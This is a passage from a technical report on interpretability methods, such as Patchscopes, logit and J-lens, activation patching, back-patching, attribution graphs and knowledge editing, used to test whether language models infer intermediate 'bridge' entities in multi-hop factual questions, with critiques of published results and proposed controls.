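In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer on average, as we would expect from latent inference. But it was often almost as easy to read when the model gave the wrong answer, so its presence doesn't reliably show whether the model completed the chain. The three-layer delay in Llama 3 8B fits the researchers' explanation that the bridge appears too late in failed cases. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failed cases.

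The answer columns help calibrate the method because a model about to write the correct answer must have the information it needs in its last hidden states. Patchscopes still failed to find that information in 14–29% of these cases. If it missed bridges at the same rate, the true bridge figure for Llama 3 8B would be about 62% (0.46/0.74) instead of 46%.

False positives are also likely. The researchers tried every target layer and sampled three continuations each time, which gives 96 attempts per source layer in a 32-layer model. Suppose a random continuation names a particular well-known country 1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, that country would appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 62%. Some of the correct answers they found when the model's output was wrong may therefore be due to chance. Others may have been represented in the model, but less strongly than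 another answer.

The method also affects where the bridge seems to appear. In Llama 2 13B, most of the early readings depended on inserting the state into the second prompt at an early or middle layer. Inserting it after the final layer, which is roughly equivalent to the logit lens, revealed the bridge only in states from later layers. Using the logit lens on the same model could therefore make the first step appear to happen late.

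Yang, Kassner and colleagues repeated the Patchscopes experiment on SOCRATES with Mistral 7B, using only questions whose two facts the model could recall. The standard second prompt uses Syria as an example, which could have made country names more likely, so they replaced Syria with the computer game StarCraft. They could read country bridges more often than year bridges, in line with the higher accuracy on questions with country bridges.

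The difference might still come partly from the method. A prompt designed to elicit an entity and its description suits a country such as Cambodia better than a year such as 1984. To check this, an experimenter could apply Patchscopes to sentences that state the country or the year outright. If it recovers stated years less often than stated countries, it may also be failing to detect some intermediate years that are present in the hidden states.

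### Readable bridges that the model does not use

Ye and colleagues tested the link between readability and reasoning in small models they had trained from scratch. They applied the logit lens after layer 5, at the token for the first relation ("boss" in "Ann's boss's friend").

| Stage of training | Bridge readable, ID first fact | Bridge readable, OOD first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 92.1% | 67.7% |
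| Success on held-out combinations of ID facts | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Success with an OOD first fact as well | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The bridge was readable in 92.1% of cases even during memorization, when the model could answer almost no new two-hop questions. A successful reading therefore didn't mean the model could use the bridge to work out an answer.

Word order probably explains this. As in the earlier example of "Finn's boss's doctor", training on single facts also trains the first step of a two-hop question, so the bridge would be readable even if the later layers did not use it.

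The comparison between ID and OOD facts is less clear. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference in readability during the middle stage, when the model could use only bridges it reached through ID facts, but the logit lens figures differ by 17.5 points. The gap shrinks to 1.3 points (99.9% against 98.6%) when the researchers run the state through the model's remaining layers before reading it.

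In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that the hidden states of a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained the intermediate answer at a position where it didn't affect the final answer. The prompts asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located. At the last token, the country was readable with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole hidden state there didn't change the final answer. The final answer did depend on the country represented at the city's name.

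### Answers that appear before the bridge

Intermediate and final answers don't always appear in the expected order in pretrained models on longer questions, so their order may not be better evidence than the presence of an intermediate answer alone. Zhang and colleagues did find the expected order in their looped model, where the bridge had formed at the first relation by layer 5 and the probability of the answer began to rise at the second relation in layer 6.

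Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the "correct" cases in their MQuAKE split for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They compared the first layer at which they could read the first bridge, at the end of the head entity, with the first layer at which they could read the final answer, at the end of the question. They call it layer-order inversion when the answer comes first. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

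| Hops | Questions with both entities readable | Answer appears first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 31.5–43.3% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 38.9–53.1% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 61.0–77.4% |

The percentages leave out questions for which one of the entities was unreadable. Of all 275 four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, 81 (29%) showed an inversion. For two-hop questions, the figure is 16%.

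Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't always work through a question one hop at a time. They propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including facts about later hops that the question's wording suggests, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer from them. They compare the early appearance of the answer to intuition. In this report's terms, it resembles a shortcut, which they model as a path parallel to the chain.

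One reply is that Patchscopes may have missed a bridge that was already there. Lennon could be present in layer 3 in a form that the method can't read until layer 6, so an answer that appeared in layer 5 would wrongly seem to come before the bridge. Merin shows how badly a reading method can miss information that is present. In four models, a digit from the question was still present at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained on prompts that differed only in that digit identified it with 79–88% average accuracy in three of the models and higher accuracy in the fourth. An ordinary probe reached only 12–27%, compared with 10% for guessing.

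However, missed bridges don't explain why inversion increases with the number of hops. From two hops to four, Llama's first bridge moved only from layer 4.6 to layer 5.6 on average, while the answer moved from layer 10.1 to layer 4.2. Any full account has to explain why the answer becomes readable so much earlier in longer questions.

The answer may appear before the first bridge by chance. Liu and colleagues warn that states from early layers often produce random text that includes common countries and cities, so they repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. For Llama's four-hop questions, the answer still appeared before the first bridge on average, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. In GPT-J, the answer appeared after the first bridge on average at every number of hops.

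The 37.2% for two-hop questions also shows how noisy the measure is, because the answer to those questions appeared on average more than five layers after the bridge. Word order could add to the noise, because in "Imagine's performer" the model reads the title before the relation.

The evidence for inversion is therefore strongest for Llama's four-hop questions and weak for two-hop questions in general. Still, it rules out the order of appearance as a test that every correct answer must pass.

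### Controls for a reading experiment

An experimenter who reports that the bridge was readable in half of all cases needs several comparisons to give that number a meaning.

| Control | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, different bridge | Replace "Imagine" with "Thriller" and look for Lennon again | Whether any question about a performer makes Lennon readable |
| Same head entity, different relation | Ask about a critic of "Imagine" | Whether the title alone brings up Lennon |
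| Unrelated entity of the same type | Look for Stevie Wonder in the "Imagine" question | How often the method finds a famous singer by chance |
| Bridge stated in the prompt | Read the state at "John Lennon" | How often the method misses an entity that is there |
| Wrong answers and missing facts | Compare with questions the model fails | Whether readability has anything to do with answering correctly |

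The unrelated entities should be as famous as the real bridge entities and be tested across the same number of layers and samples. A simple way to match them is to shuffle the bridge entities among questions of the same type.

Suppose the method finds the true bridge in 50% of questions and a shuffled one in 15%. If chance hits are as common for true bridges as for shuffled ones, the corrected rate is (0.50 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 41%. If the method also finds only 80% of the names that a prompt states outright, the bridge may be present in about 0.41/0.80 = 51% of questions. Both corrections assume that the error rates measured on the control prompts also hold for the test questions, so the experimenter should report the original numbers too.

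Probes need a further control, because traces of the input can remain throughout the prompt. Merin could identify even an irrelevant colour word at the last token with 99–100% accuracy. A probe that appears to find a computed value may therefore be reading the inputs and computing the value itself. Merin compares each probe with one that receives only the inputs. For a bridge entity, this comparison is too strict if the head entities also occur in the probe's training data, since the input-only probe can memorize which singer goes with each song. Holding out head entities from the training data avoids this problem.

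*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) adds a comparison with questions that name the bridge, to find attention heads that matter only when the model has to infer it. It then uses Patchscopes to check whether the hidden state at the head's layer contains the bridge. In one example, a state from a Korean question produced the English word "Australia". This suggests that the bridge doesn't have to be in the language of the question, so searching only for the Korean name could miss it. But the check accepts the bridge anywhere in the generated text, so a comparison with unrelated entities is especially important.

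### Reading tools from 2026

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects a weakness of the logit lens. It first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix J, which describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts:

p = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

The average includes effects at later positions as well as the current one, so the J-lens can pick up information that the model is likely to express later in the text. The logit lens, by contrast, treats the state as a prediction of the next token.

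The J-lens ranks single tokens, and Gong and colleagues extend it to full names with Concept Lens. The model first proposes complete names that begin with highly ranked tokens. The method then derives a vector for each name from the model's processing of it, and ranks the names by how well their vectors match the hidden state. In one example, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

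The researchers tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 such sentences. Concept Lens ranked the intermediate concept among the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of sentences, and for 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, another token-level method. An earlier method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%.

Most failures occurred because the model never generated the right name. When the researchers added that name to the list, it ranked in the top ten for 80–99% of sentences, depending on the model and lens. Someone studying the Imagine question already knows the bridge and can add "John Lennon" directly, but should also add other singers. The model has the question in its input while it generates names, so it could infer "John Lennon" at that stage. The ranking therefore has to show that the hidden state fits him better than the other singers.

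Activation oracles allow more open questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's hidden states. The experimenter inserts the states at placeholder tokens and could then ask which person they represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present. An oracle could also report a concept that is absent, because in this design it is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study and has probably kept that model's knowledge. If the states contain only "performer" and "Imagine", the oracle could retrieve Lennon itself.

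Intermediate answers are also harder to read in looped models. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used trained probes to follow entities along chains of 20 hops. In selected transitions between consecutive entities, the signal for the current entity rose and then fell, while the signal for the next one grew without overtaking it. A method that reports only the strongest entity would miss the next step there, so the experimenter should record the score of every entity in the chain at each layer and loop.

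## Testing whether the answer depends on the intermediate step

A hidden state can contain the bridge entity even when the model doesn't use it to produce the answer, as Merin found with city questions. To learn whether the answer depends on the bridge, an experimenter has to change the bridge and see what the model answers.

If the model inferred "Yoko Ono" from John Lennon, putting Kurt Cobain in Lennon's place should produce "Courtney Love". This is much more specific than predicting that the answer will change. Almost any damage to the network can change an answer, but random damage is very unlikely to produce the name of Cobain's wife.

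### One swap, step by step

Suppose an open model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". The experimenter can test it by patching:

1. Check that the model completes "The lead singer of Nirvana is" with "Kurt Cobain" and "The spouse of Kurt Cobain is" with "Courtney Love". Without these facts, the swap can't produce the predicted answer.
2. Run the phrase "The lead singer of Nirvana" and record the hidden state at its last token after a chosen layer, such as layer 12.
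3. Run the Imagine question and replace the hidden state at the last token of "Imagine", after the same layer, with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probabilities of "Yoko Ono" and "Courtney Love".
5. Repeat the swap at other layers.

The probabilities below are invented.

| Case | "Yoko Ono" | "Courtney Love" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 70% | 1% | 29% |
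| Latent inference | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Stored answer that the swap leaves intact | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| Plain disruption | 5% | 2% | 93% |

Inference and disruption both lower the probability of "Yoko Ono" by 65 points, so that drop alone doesn't distinguish them, but the rise in the probability of "Courtney Love" does.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized the answer, or attention may have carried the information about Lennon to the last token before layer 12, in which case the swap came too late. Repeating the swap at earlier layers helps distinguish these explanations.

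Swapping a whole hidden state also changes more than the bridge. The state at "Imagine" contains information about the song title, so the swap can remove what later layers would have used to recall a stored answer, and the result would look like disruption. The inserted state also contains information about Nirvana, and a model might go straight from the band to Courtney Love without using Cobain. A safer source would be an invented fact, such as a fictional painting that shows Kurt Cobain. No text connects the painting with Courtney Love, so only Cobain can link them. Another solution is to change only the part of the hidden state that represents the bridge.

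Blocking information is a weaker test than swapping it. Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the head entity in windows of seven layers, and checked whether the model stopped giving the correct answer. Combining this test with two reading methods, they found signs of information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of correctly answered questions. But the block stops information about the song title as well as about Lennon, so it would also disable a shortcut from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono".

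### Swaps in models trained from scratch

Ye and colleagues used a swap between two different questions, which they call cross-query semantic patching. In the small graph from the section on training from scratch, "Ann's boss's friend" leads through Ben to Cat, and Ben's teacher is Dan. Suppose a second question asks for "Hal's coach's teacher", where Hal's coach is Ivy and Ivy's teacher is Jo. The experimenter copies the hidden state at "boss" in Ann's question to the position of "coach" in Hal's. Each output then has a different meaning:

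| Output | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Dan | The later layers used the copied state as Ben and looked up his teacher |
| Jo | The swap didn't affect the answer |
| Cat | The copied state already contained the answer to Ann's question |
| Anyone else | Disruption, or a state the later layers couldn't use |

Ye and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if the output was the one in Dan's place. With 2,000 possible answers, a random output would match 0.05% of the time. The swaps worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and the researchers chose layer 5 of 8 as their reference point.

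While the model was still memorizing its training data, swaps almost never worked, even though the logit lens usually revealed the bridge. The swaps therefore showed something that the logit lens did not show, which is that a hidden state can contain Ben's name without the later layers being able to continue the chain from it.

Zhang and colleagues inserted the same bridge entity from a different context, so that the correct answer stayed the same. In "Ann's boss's friend", this would replace the state at "boss" with the state from a separate fact, that Finn's boss is also Ben. If the later layers process both states as Ben, the answer should still be Cat.

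An unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores the position. To test this, the researchers replaced the state there with random noise, and the model did much worse. The state at "friend" might already contain Cat, so they also replaced that state with one from a question with a different answer. The model could then reach Cat only by using the inserted representation of Ben.

Early in training, same-entity swaps usually failed. Their success rate later rose with the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions, first for states taken from in-distribution facts and then for states from out-of-distribution facts. This suggests that the model learns to chain facts as its different representations of Ben become interchangeable. But the noise control is fairly crude, because noise differs from a normal hidden state in every respect. Swapping in a real state for a different person would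 show more clearly that the answer depends on Ben's identity, and the test by Ye and colleagues does this.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened in training. The model couldn't use a fact as a second step if it had seen that fact only on its own, so they gave the upper layers extra training on such facts, with each fact's entity and relation supplied as hidden states instead of words. The extra training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy on the questions the model had been failing rose substantially. This supports the explanation that the chain had been breaking in the upper layers.

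### Back-patching and the choice of layers

Biran and colleagues tested why a chain of inference fails by back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one. The table shows how often back-patching between at least one pair of layers corrected a wrong answer when the model knew both facts.

| Model | Failed questions | Patch at the head entity | Patch at the last token |
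|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The highest figure means that back-patching between at least one pair of layers corrected 134 of Pythia 6.9B's 202 failures. It doesn't mean that back-patching would raise the model's accuracy on these questions to 66%, because the researchers had to use the correct answer to identify which pair worked for each question.

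Trying many pairs of layers also makes an accidental success more likely. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right name by accident, at least one would do so for 1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 63% of questions. Patches between neighbouring layers have similar effects, so the true chance rate should be lower, but Biran and colleagues don't report an estimate of it. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and so 3,160 pairs, which may have helped it do better than the smaller Llama models.

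The same rule makes back-patching look harmless, because an answer counts as preserved if just one of the 496 patches leaves it intact. Biran and colleagues report that back-patching kept the correct answer in 100% of the questions a model had already answered correctly.

The results for individual layers are better evidence than the totals. At the last token, patches worked more often when they moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. We would expect this if the model had retrieved the bridge too late and needed another chance to look up the second fact. Accidental successes would probably show less of a pattern.

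Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the patch makes early layers more likely to recall entities from later in the chain, which helps the model select the answer. Some patches would work under either explanation, so their success alone doesn't show which is right.

To measure how useful back-patching is, an experimenter should choose one pair of layers using half of the questions, test it on the other half, and report how many correct answers it changes to wrong ones. To estimate the chance rate, the experimenter can count how often any of the pairs produces the answer to a different question of the same type.

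### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. To test whether the model went through Texas or had memorized the completion, Lindsey and colleagues changed only the part of the computation that represented the intermediate step, Texas.

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, called a cross-layer transcoder. It contains 30 million features, which are artificial units that often correspond to one recognizable concept. They used it to build an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influence one another and the output:

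1. They ran the Dallas prompt, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms wherever the substitute's results differed from the model's.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They removed features and connections with little influence on the answer.
4. They examined texts that activated the remaining features and grouped related features by hand.

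The feature groups include "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some contribution from "state", and the "capital" features activate "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features jointly raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which bypasses "Texas".

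The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude shifted to other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed "say a capital", it no longer named a capital. Claude could evidently lose track of the state while still giving a capital, or stop giving a capital while still keeping track of the state.

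They then replaced Texas. To find features for California, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places:

| Inserted place | City in the source prompt | Strength multiplier | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
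| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

All five swaps produced the capital of the inserted place, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this. But the China features might raise the probability of "Beijing" whatever the question asks. Repeating the swap with a different second relation would test that possibility. If the prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, inserting California should produce Los Angeles instead of Sacramento.

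The multipliers are another reason for caution, since the American states needed a multiplier of 2 and the other places needed 8. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places outside the United States may fit less naturally into a computation about American states. The California swap is therefore more convincing evidence of how Claude normally answers this question.

The direct route from Dallas seems to have had little effect during the swaps, since "Austin" wasn't among the leading answers in any of them. But the researchers had set the Texas features to −2 times their original values, which could hide a direct route strong enough to produce "Austin" on its own. Suppose that Texas normally adds 2 points to the score for "Austin", the direct route adds 3, and the best rival has 1. If the Texas contribution were removed, "Austin" would still win with 3 points. Multiplying that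 contribution by −2 makes it −4, so "Austin" loses with a total of −1. A test with the Texas features set to zero would show more clearly whether the direct route is strong enough on its own.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured how well such graphs predict what happens in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the substitute model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the original model's answers.

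The method also holds attention patterns fixed, both in the graphs and during the interventions, so it can't show how replacing Texas would have changed which positions the model attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

### The same circuit in an open model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the state-capital experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They worked with the model's own feed-forward neurons, so their results don't depend on how accurately a substitute imitates the model. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question. They selected 23 with particularly clear descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

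Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Intervening on five of the six groups, all except "state", changed the leading answer as expected. However, the researchers chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 to report for each group. As with back-patching, choosing the setting afterwards makes success more likely.

In a more systematic test, they took the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group and scaled its activity between 0 and 2 times its normal level on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, they could change the leading answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". If the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, we would not expect disturbing that link to produce "Texas" in particular. The result suggests that the model had already identified the state and that the neuron helped it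 get from the state to the capital.

Neuronpedia, a website for examining the internals of language models, lets users run this kind of experiment on attribution graphs. In its version of the Dallas example, suppressing the "capital" step also makes the model answer "Texas".

### When more than one route contributes

The direct connection from Dallas raises the question of how much each route contributes to an answer. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes. For a two-hop question x, their formula becomes

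Suppose a prompt x asks a two-step question, in which relation r1 links entity e1 to an intermediate entity e2, and relation r2 links e2 to the answer e3. The probability that the model answers e3 can be approximated as P(e3 | x) ≈ P(hop | x) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct | x) · P(e3 | direct, x) + other routes. Here, "hop" means that the model infers e2 and uses it to reach e3, while "direct" means that it recalls e3 without using e2. Of these two routes, only the first depends on the intermediate step.

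The first term represents the hop-by-hop route. P(hop | x) is the route's weight, and the other two factors are the probabilities of retrieving the bridge and then the answer. The second term represents direct recall, which covers both stored answers and shortcuts.

Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.6 and its two retrievals succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. This route contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43 to the answer's probability. If direct recall has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds half the time, it adds 0.20, for a total of 0.63. But if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and direct recall succeeds 59% of the time, the total is also 0.63. We therefore can't infer the weights from the answer's probability alone, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate them.

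Their experiment instead looks for the positions and layers that affect the answer. It has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal question and gives the correct answer a probability P(clean).
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the head entity and record the model's internal activity.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the normal question again, but the researchers replace the activity at one position and layer with its counterpart from the corrupted run. This gives P(patched).

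The effect is P(clean) − P(patched). If the correct answer falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect of that position and layer is 0.15.

In GPT-J, early-layer changes at the last few tokens had larger effects than changes at the head entity, especially in questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, changes at the head entity mattered much more. Liu and colleagues take the early activity at the end of the question as a sign of direct recall. Information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so this activity can't have helped the model find the bridge at the head entity. They conclude that GPT-J, the weaker model, relies more on direct recall.

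That comparison is informative, but the effects aren't separate contributions that add up to the answer's probability. The noise affects everything that depends on the head entity, so replacing one hidden state can weaken both the bridge and a direct link at the same position. Effects at different places can also overlap. If three successive layers carry the same information, changing any one of them may lower the probability by 0.15, but the three effects shouldn't be added to get 0.45.

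The formula also treats the routes as alternatives whose probabilities add up. In a transformer, the routes instead contribute to the same scores, which the model then converts into probabilities. The effect of one route on the final probability therefore depends on how strong the others are.

To compare the routes, an experimenter could change the bridge and the direct cue separately and then together, each time measuring how far the answer's score leads its closest rival's. Suppose "Austin" normally leads by 5 points, but by 3 when the bridge is changed, 2 when the direct cue is changed, and 0 when both are. The bridge then accounts for 2 points and the direct cue for 3. These contributions add up to the full 5 points because neither route affects the other. When the contributions don't add up, no single percentage describes how much of the answer came from inference.

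### Changing a fact in the weights

Patching changes one run of the model, while knowledge editing changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer whenever someone asks about a particular fact. If the model uses that fact to infer a conclusion, the conclusion should change too. Zhong and colleagues created MQuAKE to test whether it does, and its questions appear throughout this field.

For example, to test how a model answers "Where does Fanta's manufacturer have its headquarters?", the experimenter first edits the model so that it names Nestlé as the manufacturer. The edit doesn't mention headquarters. After checking that the edit worked under several wordings, the experimenter asks the question. A model that chains the facts should answer "Vevey", the Swiss town where Nestlé is based, while one that relies on a direct link from Fanta to Atlanta will still answer "Atlanta".

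Direct links of this kind are probably common in MQuAKE, given how often Ju and colleagues found the head and answer entities together on Wikipedia. Their 2024 paper studied these links as an obstacle to editing. An edit can successfully change the fact about Fanta's manufacturer but leave the association between Fanta and Atlanta intact. For those questions, an unchanged answer suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one.

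The edit may also have missed the copy of the fact that the model uses in a chain. In the small models that Wang and colleagues studied, a fact could be used as the second step only if the upper layers held a separate copy of it. If a pretrained model works the same way, editing the location of Coca-Cola's headquarters in the lower layers could change the answer to a direct question without changing the two-hop answer. Liu and colleagues add that the same fact can produce different hidden states in single-hop and multi-hop questions, so an edit designed around the direct question may not take effect in the multi-hop one. They note that current editing methods concentrate on the feed-forward parts and mostly neglect knowledge in attention.

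Editing the first fact is more informative than editing the second. If the experimenter changes the second fact so that Coca-Cola's headquarters are in Oslo, the model may just repeat "Oslo" without any inference because the edit trained it to output that word, a problem already seen in Shi's experiments. In the Nestlé example, the edit never trains the model to output "Vevey", so repetition can't produce the predicted answer.

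A related test is to delete the first fact from the model. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after this deletion. This could be evidence of direct recall if the deletion was complete. A model that no longer names Fanta's manufacturer when asked might still retrieve it when answering a longer question.

Patching and editing would be more informative if researchers first sorted questions by whether the model probably recalls the answer or infers it. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, which Yang, Sun and colleagues presented at EMNLP in 2025, contrasts latent reasoning with factual shortcuts. If their labels are right and each answer depends on only one route, replacing the bridge should change the answers they labeled as latent reasoning but not those they labeled as shortcuts. Many exceptions would mean that the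 labels were wrong, that many answers used both routes, or that the intervention had damaged the model's processing.

### Limits of intervention

An intervention can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. A multiplier of 8, or a mixture of features for Dallas and the Byzantine Empire, may activate connections that are not used in ordinary answers. The experimenter can increase the strength gradually and report the lowest setting that produces the predicted answer. Applying the same change to unrelated questions also helps. If inserting California makes the model answer "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of France, the intervention is forcing an output, and the result provides little evidence about two-hop inference.

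Backup routes create the opposite problem by hiding a route that the model does use. Suppose "Austin" leads its closest rival by 5 points. Removing either the bridge or the direct link lowers the lead to 4, but removing both puts "Austin" 1 point behind. Each route looks almost irrelevant when only that route is removed, because the other compensates. Biran and colleagues say that routes other than the one they studied most likely exist.

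The examples that researchers publish are rarely a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes. The five swaps show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate place to answer the Dallas question, but they don't measure how often it does so on other questions. To estimate that rate, an experimenter would have to choose the questions, layer and intervention strength in advance and report every result. With 300 questions and a success rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5.5 percentage points.

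Outside researchers can't run this kind of test on most of the strongest current models because they don't have access to the hidden states. Anthropic had that access to Claude, so it could replace Texas inside the model. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on longer chains is among the most interesting results so far, but only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, could replace the Danube with another river inside Astra and see whether the final element changes.
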